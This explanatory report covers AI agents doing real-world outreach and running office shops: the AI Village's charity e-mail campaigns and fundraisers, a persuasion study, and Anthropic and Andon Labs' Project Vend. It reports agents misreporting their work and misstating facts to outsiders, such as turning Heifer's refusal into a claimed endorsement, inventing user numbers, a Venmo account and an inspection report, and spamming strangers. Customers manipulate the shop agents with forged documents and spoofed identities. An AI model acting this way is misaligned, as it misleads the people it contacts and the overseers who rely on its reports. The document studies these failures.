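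The same page lists more than 120 e-mails for the puzzle campaign, and the poverty page lists 60 to 70 for the other. The total is well short of 300, possibly because the staff counted attempts and the puzzle campaign was still running when the model wrote its summary.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

Heifer International, which works against hunger and poverty, was the only charity that gave the agents a real answer. Two of its representatives refused, one replying to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5. The one who replied to Sonnet 4.5 said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

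Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", although the reply didn't mention a review. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people trust a product. At this stage the other agents could still have worked out what had happened, because the message included "declined".

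The agents then stopped mentioning the refusal in their e-mails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, when o3 had done so. In another e-mail it said that Heifer's senior director had tested the tool. Haiku wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener and that one or two other charities were joining. Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had highlighted the screener's potential for addiction recovery programmes.

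Opus 4.1 had received its own refusal from Heifer and understood it correctly. It still combined the refusal with the "social proof" it had heard about from Sonnet 4.5. Over tens of e-mails it exaggerated more and more, until it was claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally".

Part of the false claim remained after the campaign in the summary on AI Digest's goal page. According to that summary, Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener", but the staff's own review contradicts this. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary and had also been the first to mistake the refusal for a review.

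The staff looked for a stated intention to deceive in the reasoning that the models write out before they act. They found none in the Claude models' reasoning about these e-mails, and they had not noticed a clear case in any of the 16 models they had run in the Village, each for dozens to hundreds of hours. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the refusal and the "social proof" claim, with nothing to connect them. The staff call this doublethink, meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing the conflict.

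The sales pitch format probably explains much of this invention. Pitches usually include an endorsement and some user numbers, so a model that has learned from many pitches will tend to write both. Of the two notes in Opus 4.1's file, only "social proof" fitted that part of the e-mail. When Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers for the puzzle game, its entire reasoning was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which did not include checking whether it had any numbers. The imaginary venue budget of 2025 similarly filled a gap in a plan.

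This explanation also covers the puzzle campaign, which wasn't prompted by a confusing reply from a charity. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model arrives at its output, so the lack of a stated intention doesn't prove that the agents were merely confused. The staff leave the question open. The answer makes little difference to Heifer, whose name was on a false endorsement either way, but it matters more for the remedy. If the agents were filling gaps, telling them to be honest may do little, and the scaffold should instead make them find the original message before they write anything about a third party.

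GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two agents outside the Claude family, sent seven e-mails each. GPT-5 made the same false claims about Heifer and invented endorsements, and the staff suspect it would have gone further if it had sent dozens. Gemini's e-mails were all truthful. The Claude models' puzzle pitches typically went wrong after five to ten e-mails, so Gemini may have stopped before it reached that point. It was also locked out of its mailbox for much of the poverty campaign. But GPT-5 went wrong within seven e-mails, so the small number Gemini sent probably doesn't fully explain its record.

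### Thank-you letters and complaints

In December the agents wrote to strangers again, this time with real addresses. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week, and said an act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of thank-you e-mails, mostly to software developers and educators. Opus 4.5 discovered that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reveals the author's e-mail address.

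The agents soon began counting e-mails sent instead of appreciation received. A procedure called "Law M" required them to see Gmail's "Message sent" notice and find the e-mail in the Sent folder. Their count of verified acts reached 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. By then they had one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's public logs to reconstruct one of these acts. Pike is a co-creator of the programming language Go and of UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. Opus 4.5 e-mailed him over four sessions, which took about six minutes in total. It typed his address in the first, the subject in the second and the body in the third. In the fourth it clicked "Send", saw the number of sent e-mails rise from 58 to 59, and declared the act complete.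 The agent checked carefully and was right that it had sent the e-mail, but Binksmith had asked for confirmation from the recipient, which a Sent folder can't provide.

Pike replied with a furious public post. Haiku 4.5 e-mailed Hickey to praise him for creating the programming language Clojure, and in *Thanks AI!* he compared the e-mail to a third-grader's homework. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people isn't a kindness and asked them to discuss this with the whole Village.

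None of these people complained about false statements. Willison objects to agents sending unsolicited e-mail to real people without human review, because he thinks a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He argues that the staff's earlier review missed this point by concentrating on the agents' errors. He also criticises signing the e-mails as Claude, which led some people to blame Anthropic, though Anthropic did not help run the trial.

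Together, the two campaigns suggest that greater competence can make this problem worse. In an early version of their review, quoted by Willison, the staff called it lucky that the agents invented most of the addresses, because this protected people from the e-mails. That protection ended once the agents could find real addresses.

Binksmith replied that the staff had now told the agents not to send unsolicited e-mail, and probably should have done so during the poverty goal. He thought the e-mails had wasted little time, but people had reacted more negatively than the staff expected. The agents stopped sending them and began preparing contributions to other people's software instead. He then ruled out unsolicited GitHub comments and code changes too.

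Such a rule works only as long as the models follow it. Willison first thought that AI Digest should have cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere, so some instruction would still be necessary. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the staff had added a tool for agents to request approval before contacting a stranger. A bug lost all the requests from the tool's first day.

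### Two fundraisers

The Village's best outreach result came from its first goal, in spring 2025, when four agents had to choose a charity and raise money for it. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, $1,984 in all. The agents ran for 30 days, about two hours a day.

Sonnet 3.7 did most of the useful work. It set up a page on the donation site JustGiving, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and took questions from the public. Its most popular posts, according to AI Digest's summary of the campaign, were a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about donations to malaria prevention. Reddit suspended o1, another agent, for being a bot before it had earned enough standing to post about the fundraiser.

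Even then, the agents had trouble with e-mail. Several typed the subject line into the recipient field. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a thank-you e-mail to donors because thanking them tends to bring in more donations, but it made up the address. A person had to explain that debugging would not help.

The agents repeated the fundraiser in April 2026 with much more capable models, but raised only $510 from 17 donors. They made several websites, two games, a quiz and a promotional video. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says they raised less mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along; viewers had been the main source of donations the year before. The public could no longer write in the agents' chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer new.

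If she is right, the $1,984 reflects the audience's interest more than the persuasiveness of the agents' writing. But other things had also changed. In 2026 the agents needed approval to contact strangers, and approvals were slow. They also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, who are unlikely to donate. On one blogging site for agents, Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten Twitter followers, while Sonnet 3.7 had attracted hundreds. Because the agents also did some of their outreach worse, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall came from lost novelty.

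Recruitment for the park reading followed the same pattern. Schiavo, who answered a tweet, and two guests agreed to help, and all three had already shown an interest in what the agents were doing. The agents had also contacted more than 50 charities that had shown no such interest, and the only replies were two refusals from Heifer. Schiavo had expected many people to ignore the request for a host as spam.

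### Persuasion in a controlled conversation

The results of a real campaign depend on the audience, the occasion and the sender as well as the text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the conversation in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a written chat and rated their agreement again. The computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI model, a human persuader or a control conversation about a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

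The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The AI models still changed people's minds more than any human group did.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
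|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results significantly. Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed made a much larger difference, reducing its lead over the coached debaters to zero. Without those limits, the AI answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

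The likely explanation is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups, human and AI, those that made more claims persuaded more. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to the participant's sense that the partner had made things up.

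In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by just under 7 pence. The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

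These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

Cold e-mails have little in common with these experiments except that both use written text. The participants had chosen to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. They couldn't end the conversation before the second exchange, whereas someone with a full inbox can delete an e-mail after reading the subject line. The experiments therefore measure how well AI persuades people who are already paying attention, and most cold e-mails never get that attention. Opus 4.1, one of the models in the study, was also one of the agents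 whose e-mails to charities got almost no replies.

The AI also loses much of its advantage when it communicates by e-mail. It can't respond to an objection until the reader writes back, and writing quickly doesn't help if the reader opens the message days later. The study cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. That may hold for policy arguments, but Pike and Hickey were angry because a machine had thanked them.

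The researchers also found the participants, provided the money and arranged the donation. The fundraising agents in the Village had to do much of this themselves, and they often failed at it. The study is good evidence that current models can persuade, but an agent can't benefit from that ability without a listener and a working donation page.

The finding about false claims is most relevant to the Heifer e-mails. If people respond to the number of claims and seldom notice which are false, an invented endorsement could well persuade a casual reader. A charity considering a partnership would probably be harder to fool, because it can check with Heifer.

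### Replies, sign-ups and guests

An agent's report that it sent a message needs checking before it counts as outreach. Sonnet 3.7 once reported that it had sent promotional emails for its online store and had pages on Instagram and Google, but a fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened.

Replies are a better measure, but someone has to read them. In the poverty campaign, the agents received a refusal from one organisation and treated it as a success. A response rate would also count Van Rossum's "Stop" as a reply. A principal checking on an agent's outreach should therefore ask to see the replies as well as the total.

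Sign-up counts were a poor guide to attendance at the San Francisco events. Eight people had signed up two days before the 2025 reading, and 23 came. In 2026, more than 70 signed up and 15 came. If the agents had ordered one meal per sign-up based on those counts, most of the 2025 guests would have gone hungry and the 2026 guests would have had more than four meals each. A few late sign-ups in 2025 may have narrowed that year's gap.

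Attendance and money received are the hardest measures to inflate, but an agent can still compare them with the wrong target. The agents in the 2026 fundraiser believed they had beaten the previous year's total, which they thought was $232 because they had seen only one of the donation pages. The real total was $1,984, which they learned only when Binksmith corrected them.

### Why outreach gets ahead of the arrangements

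Writing is the one part of an errand that a language model does directly. It can write an invitation in seconds, but booking a room requires a reply from the venue, a contract and usually a payment. This may explain why the tweet advertising the 2025 event went out before there was a venue.

But a venue inquiry is also just an e-mail, so the ease of writing can't explain why the agents sent so few of them in 2025. A more likely reason is that an invitation is finished once it is online, while an agent has to follow up on an inquiry for days. Outreach also requires correct addresses and working links, and the agents were bad at those too, although they composed the messages well.

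Quick feedback may also draw agents towards outreach. Sonnet's request for a host brought an offer on the day Schiavo saw it, and the mosquito jokes got a visible response on Twitter. The e-mail campaigns are harder to explain this way, because the agents kept going through days without replies. But they did get confirmation within seconds that each message had been sent. In December they used these confirmations to keep score, whereas a half-finished booking gives them nothing similar to count.

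An agent also faces no immediate consequences for making a false promise. None of the agents that misused Heifer's name had to deal with Heifer, and Schiavo had to manage without the guide that Sonnet 3.7 had promised her. The harm comes later and to someone else, so nothing in the session pushes the agent to secure an arrangement before announcing it. This lets an agent overpromise but doesn't make it do so, since Gemini's e-mails were truthful even though false claims would have had no immediate consequences for it either. The agents did stop their thank-you campaign once complaints arrived, but the staff banned it at about the same time, so the complaints alone may not have been enough.

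Some people make up for an agent's poor arrangements, as Schiavo and the chat's viewers did for the 2025 reading. In the 2026 fundraiser, a supporter called Minuteandone noticed that links in the video descriptions were broken and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't. With this help, an agent's outreach can appear to succeed even when its logistics fail, because guests find a host and a working link when they arrive. The charities gave no such help, and the outreach to them failed along with everything else.

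Novelty probably drew people to the Village's agents more than the agents' writing did. Schiavo suspects that the other guests came mostly out of curiosity, as she did, and Tekofsky counts lost novelty among the reasons for the weaker fundraiser. Some novelty remained by the second event in June 2026, though most of those who signed up stayed at home. But novelty can't explain the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Models can persuade without it, at least when someone has agreed to listen.

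## Office shops run by Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, began Project Vend, a trial in which Claude ran a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A shopkeeper serves the same customers every day and its bad promises show up in the accounts, whereas the AI Village's agents could make a promise to a stranger and then move on to their next goal. The shop lost money in its first month. By the end of the year, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, Anthropic was reporting regular profits, but customers could still talk Claude into absurd deals.

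Project Vend shows fairly clearly how an agent loses money running a shop. It is much less clear which remedies helped, because nobody ran a second shop for comparison, and Anthropic and Andon Labs often changed several things at once. Both companies also had an interest in the results. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, and it was an early customer of Andon Labs, according to one of that company's founders in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview.

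### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. According to the system prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included a starting balance and a warning against orders much larger than the machine and storeroom could hold.

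Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also use e-mail to contact wholesalers and ask for physical help. It kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in the context window.

Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, coming to the office to restock the fridge. They charged the shop an hourly fee for this but answered questions for free. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails. Real goods and money changed hands in the office, but Claudius didn't have to handle any trouble a real supplier might have caused.

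Claudius did some of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to take them. When staff tried to make it misbehave, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

The shop still lost money. Anthropic's chart of its net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*, shows a fall after Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, a brief recovery and then a sharp drop. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to Claudius selling the cubes for less than it had paid. On the worst day, according to a New Yorker article cited in Futurism's *Bot Business Owner*, a cut-price sale of cubes reduced the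 shop's net worth by 17 per cent.

### Selling below cost

An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, an expensive and very dense metal, and others then wanted their own. Claudius readily responded to the demand for what it called "specialty metal items", quoting prices without finding out what the items would cost.

Suppose a customer asks for a cube, and the agent guesses that a supplier will charge $60. It quotes $75, expecting to earn $15. The customer then asks for a 25 per cent staff discount, and the agent agrees, which lowers the price to $56.25. When the agent orders the cube, it turns out to cost $80 with delivery, so the shop loses $23.75. If the shop earns $1 on each can of drink, it has to sell 24 cans to recover that. The table separates the effects of the wrong guess and the discount.

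| | No discount (price $75) | 25 per cent off (price $56.25) |
|---|---|---|
| The cube costs $60, as guessed | $15 profit | $3.75 loss |
| The cube costs $80 | $5 loss | $23.75 loss |

The 25 per cent discount causes a loss even if the guess is right, because the margin is only 20 per cent of the price. To break even on a cube that costs $80, the agent would have to quote $106.67 before the discount, which it can work out only if it knows the cost.

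People on Slack talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it let many others use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

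Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase. Claudius had announced a new policy on discounts, but nothing prevented it from issuing codes, and it issued more. Each new request came at the end of the context window, from a customer waiting for an answer, and probably outweighed the older policy, if the policy was still in the window.

The shop also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online in the United States, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When a customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, it didn't change anything.

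For a time, Claude told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. When o3 invented a budget in the AI Village, it wasted the agents' own time. An invented payment account is worse for a shop, because a customer may send money to a stranger or decide not to buy after the payment fails. Anthropic doesn't say how many payments went astray.

On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address, and the next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff told it that it couldn't, it tried to send several e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day.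 Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security supposedly told it that someone had modified it as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

### Records, costs and checks

Anthropic kept the shop open and tried to fix its faults. By December 2025, when it published *Project Vend* (2025), its report on the second phase, Anthropic had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. San Francisco had a second machine, and New York and London had one each. Anthropic hadn't trained a model specifically to keep a shop or added any new defences against manipulation.

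Weekly losses became rare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a company chart in which heavy losses in April and May gave way to steady weekly profits from October. Anthropic doesn't explain whether these profits account for the cost of running the models or the hours people put in, so they are better evidence that the agent had learned to price goods above cost than that the business could support itself.

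The first improvement was a customer relationship management system, a database of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Claudius could look up orders there instead of relying on its context window or notes. Anthropic's chart marks when Claudius received the system, but the company doesn't report the system's separate effect on discounts or margins.

The stock records also changed to always show what Claudius had paid for each item. This addresses the wrong guess in the invented sale, at least for goods already in stock. For new requests, Claudius received a web browser to compare suppliers and check prices and delivery times. It could also create payment links to collect the money before placing an order, so a customer could no longer order a cube and then refuse to pay for it. Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself and had to go to a person for each purchase.

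Anthropic counts compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions required it to research both before replying, and it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy. Such a rule also solves the problem of forgotten resolutions, because the scaffold supplies it each time and the agent doesn't have to remember it.

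### The manager and the merchandise agent

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Claudius had to report to Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. One of its rules was "No pricing under 50% margin". If margin means the share of the price that the shop keeps, a cube that cost the shop $80 would have to sell for at least $160, and a 25 per cent discount would still leave a profit of $40.

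After Seymour Cash arrived as manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop could easily lose more money this way, because a full refund gives up the whole price of a sale and a 25 per cent discount only a quarter. Seymour Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic suggests that the business may have made money despite its manager.

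The manager, Seymour Cash, also made an arithmetic error. In a message that Anthropic reproduces, it put the quarter's revenue target at $15,000 and revenue so far at $2,649.20, then gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The $63.55 error does no harm in a motivational message, but an error like it would matter in a supplier's invoice.

Some nights, the two agents spent hours exchanging increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic later stopped with firmer prompts. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the manager had many of the same blind spots as the employee it was supposed to check. The manager approved nearly nine out of ten requests for special treatment. A human manager who did that would also be a weak control, but another person might be stricter.

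A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. Anthropic considers it more successful than the manager, partly because it had a clearly separate job and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. According to The Decoder, its stress balls sold best and earned a margin of more than 40 per cent, while hats with the shop's brand name sold at a 50 per cent loss. Some types of tungsten cube finally made a profit. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house, so the improvement came partly from new equipment and human labour.

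It is hard to say how much any one change contributed. Anthropic also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, and says its staff had grown tired of asking for discounts. The message from Seymour Cash refers to the third quarter, so the manager was already at work some time before steady profits began in October. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the newer model may explain part of the turnaround, although the report doesn't give the exact date it took over the shop.

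### Mistakes that better records didn't prevent

The agents could now price a canned drink, but they still handled unusual requests badly. A product engineer asked whether the shop would sign a contract fixing the price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions directly in January, and whoever gained from the change in price would pay the other the difference.

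The agents had found one supplier that charged between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound. At $0.80 the shop would owe the customer $60, and at $0.50 the customer would owe the shop $60. The shop was betting on the price of onions without charging for the risk. The contract was also illegal under the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans this kind of trading. Another employee told the agents about the law, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

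When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it could not identify them. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. When a colleague pointed out both problems, it replied that the manager would have to approve the appointment anyway.

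Staff also exploited a vote on the manager's name. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the trial had to restore Seymour Cash to the job.

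A person spotted each of these mistakes before it cost much. Anthropic's staff liked to trick the agents, but they also knew about onion law and the minimum wage and were willing to speak up. An agent that sells to the public would have fewer customers who correct its mistakes.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders test the shop for the first time, at the Wall Street Journal. The reporter Joanna Stern, whose account appears in To Vima, took in deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged the contents. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch-screen. It had no locks or sensors, so Claudius had only the information people gave it or recorded in its system. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80 on its own.

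The newsroom began with the old version of Claudius, based on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day when everything was free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

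Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, as well as bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person let the purchase through or the limit didn't work. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the approver is part of an experiment and curious to see what happens.

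One morning, Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there. Claudius had made up the cash, as it had the Venmo account.

After a week, the newsroom switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version ended the free offers and for a while refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed the documents on to Seymour Cash, which accepted them after the two discussed them, and everything became free again.

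To reject the minutes, Seymour Cash needed a way to check who sat on the board. It got the news from Claudius, which had got it from Long, and neither agent asked Anthropic or Andon Labs. A second agent adds little protection if it gets its facts from the first.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window filled up with conversations, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. This explanation fits the first failure, which came after a very long argument. It fits the second less well, because an agent with plenty of room in its context window could also have believed the convincing forgery behind it. Anthropic also said that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the models it provides to ordinary Claude users.

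### Andon Labs' other machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Six models had run them, more than 500 people had used them, and sales totaled just over $14,000, about $2,000 a machine. The seven may well include Anthropic's, since some of the agents quoted in the report use the name of Anthropic's shop, Vendings and Stuff. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

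The largest loss in the report was only on paper. An agent based on Sonnet 4 declared a happy hour in which everything cost $1, and offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer, called Ben in the report, asked to take this offer 1,000 times. The agent first misunderstood and offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him use that credit to pay both the $1,000 and $13 for other orders, which left him with $48,987.

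The shop could never have supplied goods worth that much, because it had only about $1,000. Yet in a message about the happy hour, the agent called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection". It had also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1 during the same promotion. When someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders.

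A customer had also asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent gave Ben ten out of ten for trust while he was ruining the shop, and it seemed to prioritize these scores over profit. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its goal and asking whether a plan was feasible often got it to act sensibly again, at least when a member of staff or a well-meaning customer did so.

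Agents based on OpenAI's models also made things up to satisfy people. GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used a special program to fill Amazon shopping carts. It had no such tool, but when he challenged it, it named the program and listed its settings. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team. When asked for the members' names, it reasoned that it shouldn't fabricate real ones, but then supplied four. It also cited a nonexistent safety inspection report, gave a false link to it and claimed to have e-mailed a copy, even though it had noted in its reasoning that it had neither the report nor a way to send e-mail.

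These cases come closer to deliberate deception than the false endorsements in the AI Village, where the staff found no stated intention to deceive in the Claude models' reasoning. Andon Labs says most false statements by its agents still look unintentional, for instance because the right information has dropped out of the context window. It uses other language models to monitor for misbehaviour, but these receive only a short stretch of messages and often can't determine whether a claim is true.

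The scaffold caused one of the most dangerous incidents. Slack passed only people's names to the agent, so it couldn't tell an Andon Labs employee from a customer who had copied that employee's profile. People used this to convince the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to complete each purchase. Human review also stopped an agent's e-mail to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking to license new language-processing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a million dollars.

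People also caused trouble by being absent. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and once its team didn't respond for a while when customers were asking for their money back. A manager agent based on Sonnet 4 wrote page after page about a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. It couldn't pay the refunds itself, so it only needed to tell the customers about the delay and wait.

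### Results from 2026

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a much more confident view from Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs. He said that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. The steady profits from October support the first claim, but he offered no comparison with a human shopkeeper to support the second. By then his company had moved on to larger trials, including Andon Market, a San Francisco shop described in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

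Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which had to obtain supplies for attendees. They tried to trick it, but it refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also rejected a letter from the hotel that one editor had forged with the names of senior Fortune staff.

This may not show progress since the newsroom trial, where forged papers had worked. Petersson's reaction suggests that the letter was meant to obtain illegal goods, and Claudius had already refused sensitive orders in its first month. A forged letter asking for free snacks would be a better comparison with the newsroom trial.

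Vendo did worse at the ordinary part of the job. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Lichtenberg doesn't explain how Vendo discovered that its notes were false.

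### Weak tools or a wish to please

In its first report, Anthropic attributed many of Claudius's mistakes to missing tools and instructions that weren't careful enough, and expected better models to help too. It suggested that Claudius might have given discounts because the model was trained as a helpful assistant, and thought stronger prompts could soon fix this. Andon Labs was harsher in August, calling all its agents very sycophantic, or too eager to please, and saying they had obviously been trained as helpful chatbots rather than business managers. By December, Anthropic also suspected that training to be helpful caused many of the problems.

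If an agent sells at a loss because it has no record of what an item cost, better records solve the problem. If it has the record and still sells at a loss to please the customer, a more capable model may not help, because it may find more ways to please customers.

The cubes fit the first explanation. Claudius hadn't looked up what they cost, and losses became rarer after Anthropic gave it cost data and required it to check. The $1 Cybertruck fits the second much better. The agent didn't need a stock database to know that a car costs more than a dollar, and it calculated the gap as soon as someone asked. It could have seen the problem earlier but didn't look for it while the customers were happy. Seymour Cash's record also supports the second explanation, since its job was to be strict and it still granted most requests.

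A wish to please explains only some of these failures. Andon Labs also attributes the happy hour partly to poor general judgement, and a model with better judgement might have stopped sooner. The copied Slack profile worked because the agent lacked information about who was speaking. An agent less eager to please might have been fooled too, because following its employer's orders is part of the job. The fix for this is a scaffold that verifies identity and doesn't let a chat message or an attached document change who is in charge.

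Language models' tendency to please people comes from training, so different training can weaken it. Latent Space's summary of its interview with Andon Labs' founders reports that Claude lied, avoided refunds and fixed prices in a competitive version of Vending-Bench, the company's simulated vending business. An agent that avoids refunds has stopped giving money away, but few companies would want it to serve their customers. The same summary says that groups of agents can slide back into behaving like helpful assistants, so an agent may be ruthless in one setting and too accommodating in another.

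Separating the two explanations would require testing a new model in the old scaffold and an old model in the new one, with customers who had used neither. The newsroom trial came closest by testing an older and a newer version on the same staff, but the model and the manager changed together, and the reporters had a week of practice before the second round.

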